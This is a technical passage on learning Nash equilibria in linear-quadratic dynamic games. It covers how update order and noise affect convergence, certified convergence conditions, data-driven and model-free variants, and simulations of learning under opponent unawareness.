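With three players, whether the method converges can depend on the order in which they update. In one of their examples, the state follows dx/dt = u₁ + u₂ + u₃, every state weight is ½ and every player has weight 1 on its own effort. Player 1 also puts weight 4.5 on player 3's effort, player 2 puts the same weight on player 1's, and player 3 on player 2's. The game has an equilibrium where all gains equal 1. Near this equilibrium, each round multiplies the error by 0.30 if the players update in the order 1, 2, 3, by 2 if they update in the order 1, 3, 2, and by about 1.36 if they update simultaneously.

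The example depends on players' costs including one another's effort. In a scalar game where no player's cost includes another's effort, a player's update reacts equally to an error in any other player's gain, so the order of updates does not affect the local speed of convergence for any number of players.

Noise makes the differences between update schemes larger in a second example, which Handwerker and colleagues built to show these effects. It has three players and two state coordinates, and a factor s scales all the noise. The equilibrium stops attracting simultaneous updates at s ≈ 4.6 and updates in the order 1, 2, 3 at s ≈ 5.7, but it still attracts updates in the order 2, 1, 3 at the highest noise level tested. At s = 6, the order 2, 1, 3 converged in about 30 rounds, the order 1, 2, 3 moved away from the equilibrium, and simultaneous updates made the system unstable after 33 rounds.

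### What one can check before running

The method of Handwerker and colleagues must start from stabilising gains, which they show how to construct from the game's matrices alone. They treat all players as one controller and subtract a multiple of the identity from A, large enough that the system is stable with zero gains. They then solve the one-player problem, reduce this multiple, and repeat. If any gains can stabilise the system, this takes a finite number of rounds. In their three-player example with s = 1, it took two rounds and 16 policy-iteration steps, and the main method then converged in nine iterations.

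A user can thus ensure in advance that the run starts and stays stable, but not that it converges. How the run starts can also determine which player ends up with the higher cost. In the hand-solved game with a = 5, a single controller would give both players the gain 2.414. If the run starts from these gains and player 1 updates first, player 1 cuts its gain to about 2.264 and player 2 raises its own to compensate. The gains move apart until player 2's cost is about 22.9 and player 1's is about 1.09. If player 2 updates first, the costs are reversed.

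Their local convergence test, including a simpler version based on norms, again requires the equilibrium. *Certified Nash Equilibrium Learning for Nonzero-Sum Jump-Diffusion Games* avoids this by placing all the conditions around the starting gains. Let T be the policy-iteration update, K⁰ the start and δ the radius of a ball around it. The user must show that:

- all gains in the ball keep the system stable;
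- the joint linear system for the new gains has one solution throughout the ball;
- the derivative of T has norm at most q < 1 throughout the ball;
- the first step, of length η, satisfies η ≤ (1 − q)δ.

Every update then stays in the ball and multiplies distances by at most q. The ball contains exactly one equilibrium, and after l updates the error is at most qˡη/(1 − q).

The same argument works in the hand-solved game. With starting gains of 4.5 and 0.25 and δ = 0.15, the derivative's norm stays below 0.35 in the ball. The first update moves the gains to about 4.570 and 0.228, a step of length 0.073, so an equilibrium must lie within 0.073/0.65 ≈ 0.11 of the start. The actual distance is 0.088.

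If the conditions hold, an equilibrium also exists, which no general theorem guarantees when the state has several coordinates. If they fail at the starting point, the user can run the algorithm and test them again at a later iterate. But bounding the derivative over a whole ball takes much more work than evaluating it at one point, and a starting point far from an equilibrium will usually fail the test even when the algorithm would converge from it.

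### Players who lack the model

In the data-driven versions of their iterations, Nortmann and colleagues let the players reach an equilibrium without knowing the dynamics or one another's costs. The players run scheduled experiments. This can work because a player doesn't need to know A, or the others' input matrices and gains, separately. While the others hold their gains fixed, the state follows

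x(t+1) = A₋ᵢx(t) + Bᵢuᵢ(t)

Without noise, a player with mᵢ actions and n state coordinates can recover A₋ᵢ and Bᵢ from n + mᵢ sufficiently varied steps, so two steps are enough in a scalar game. The player can then compute its update, and the next experiment can begin. If another player changed its gain during the experiment, the data would come from two different systems.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Linear-Quadratic Discrete-Time Dynamic Games with Unknown Dynamics*, object that scheduled experiments require cooperation. A player might lower its cost by departing from the schedule, especially with discounting, which gives the early steps the most weight. In the paper's method, the players use data recorded before the game begins and never identify the matrices. If the records are varied enough, every possible trajectory of a given length is a weighted sum of recorded pieces,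 so the players can predict the effect of any plan directly from the records.

The records must contain all players' actions and the system's outputs, but not the state. For two players with one action each, three state coordinates, three steps of recent history and a 15-step plan, a single record must be at least 59 steps long. Huang and colleagues prove that the finite-horizon game played from such data has exactly the same feedback equilibria as the game with a known model. In the infinite-horizon game, the players replan over a moving window, and under further assumptions their costs approach those of an equilibrium as the window grows. However, the equations contain every player's cost weights, which the experiments of Nortmann and colleagues do not require.

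The jump-diffusion paper also has a version of policy iteration that works from data. It records one batch of states and actions while all players explore randomly, then reuses this batch in every later iteration. Each player's evaluation step becomes a regression. With sufficiently varied data and exact averages, the regressions reproduce the policy-iteration sequence, so its local guarantee carries over. The guarantee doesn't cover the sampling error of a finite batch. The formulas for the certificate also contain the system matrices, so players without a model cannot compute it as written.

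### Players unaware of their opponents

All these methods let the players coordinate or pool information. In *Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games*, by contrast, each player sees only the state and its own actions, and behaves as if it were alone. It keeps its policy fixed for a period, adding a little random exploration, then fits a one-player linear model to that period's data by least squares and adopts the optimal policy for that model. The periods grow geometrically in length, and the exploration shrinks.

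The model wrongly leaves out the other players, but the estimate of A includes their influence and approaches A₋ᵢ. Each player therefore computes a slightly noisy best response to the others' previous gains, so the procedure behaves like simultaneous best response.

The paper proves convergence to the equilibrium if all permitted gains keep the system stable, best responses are well behaved, and a simultaneous best response multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by at most a fixed factor below 1. The last condition implies that the equilibrium is unique. If that factor is far enough below 1 and exploration follows the standard schedule, the error falls like t^(−1/4), up to a logarithmic factor.

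Simulations of two firms that set output in a market with slowly adjusting prices matched this rate, which is slow. In the market where prices adjusted most slowly, the fitted curve gives an error of about 1 per cent in the feedback gains after 720 million steps. When the firms could also see total output, they reached that accuracy about six times faster.

Two further experiments violate the conditions. In a market where some permitted gains make the price unstable, the price diverged in 52 per cent of 200 runs, and the other runs converged. A market with four firms appears to have only one equilibrium, but simultaneous best response multiplies small errors near it by up to 1.116. All 200 runs ended in a cycle between two sets of strategies, each the best response to the other.

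Another experiment has two players and several equilibria. The state is a single number that grows when neither player acts (a = 1.07), and the discount factor is 0.9999. The experiment consists of 100 runs from random starting strategies, each with 120 updates per player.

| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| State explodes | 35% |
| Strategies oscillate | 36% |
| Equilibrium with gains 0.891 and 0.498 | 5% |
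| Equilibrium with gains 0.372 and 1.142 | 24% |

This is the kind of oscillation that simultaneous best response produces in the hand-solved game. From the mismatched pair 0.891 and 1.142, the players move to 0.372 and 0.498, and then back. Any two equilibria of a two-player game create such a cycle for simultaneous best response if both players' gains differ between them. Here both pairs keep the state stable, so the cycle can continue indefinitely. Although the players update at different times and the gap between their updates can widen each time, the periods grow much faster than the gap, so nearly all the data behind a player's new gain soon reflect the other's old one.

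Learning is also slow near the first equilibrium, where each update shrinks a small error only to 0.971 of its size in the worst direction. About 3 per cent of the error therefore remains after 120 updates. The scalar formulas reproduce the factor of 0.971 and show that it comes from the constant terms in the players' policies. The gains alone would give about 0.94.

The paper reports that the game has at least two equilibria. The scalar formulas give a third, with both gains at about 0.69. Simultaneous best response moves away from it, so more runs of the same algorithm would almost certainly not have found it.
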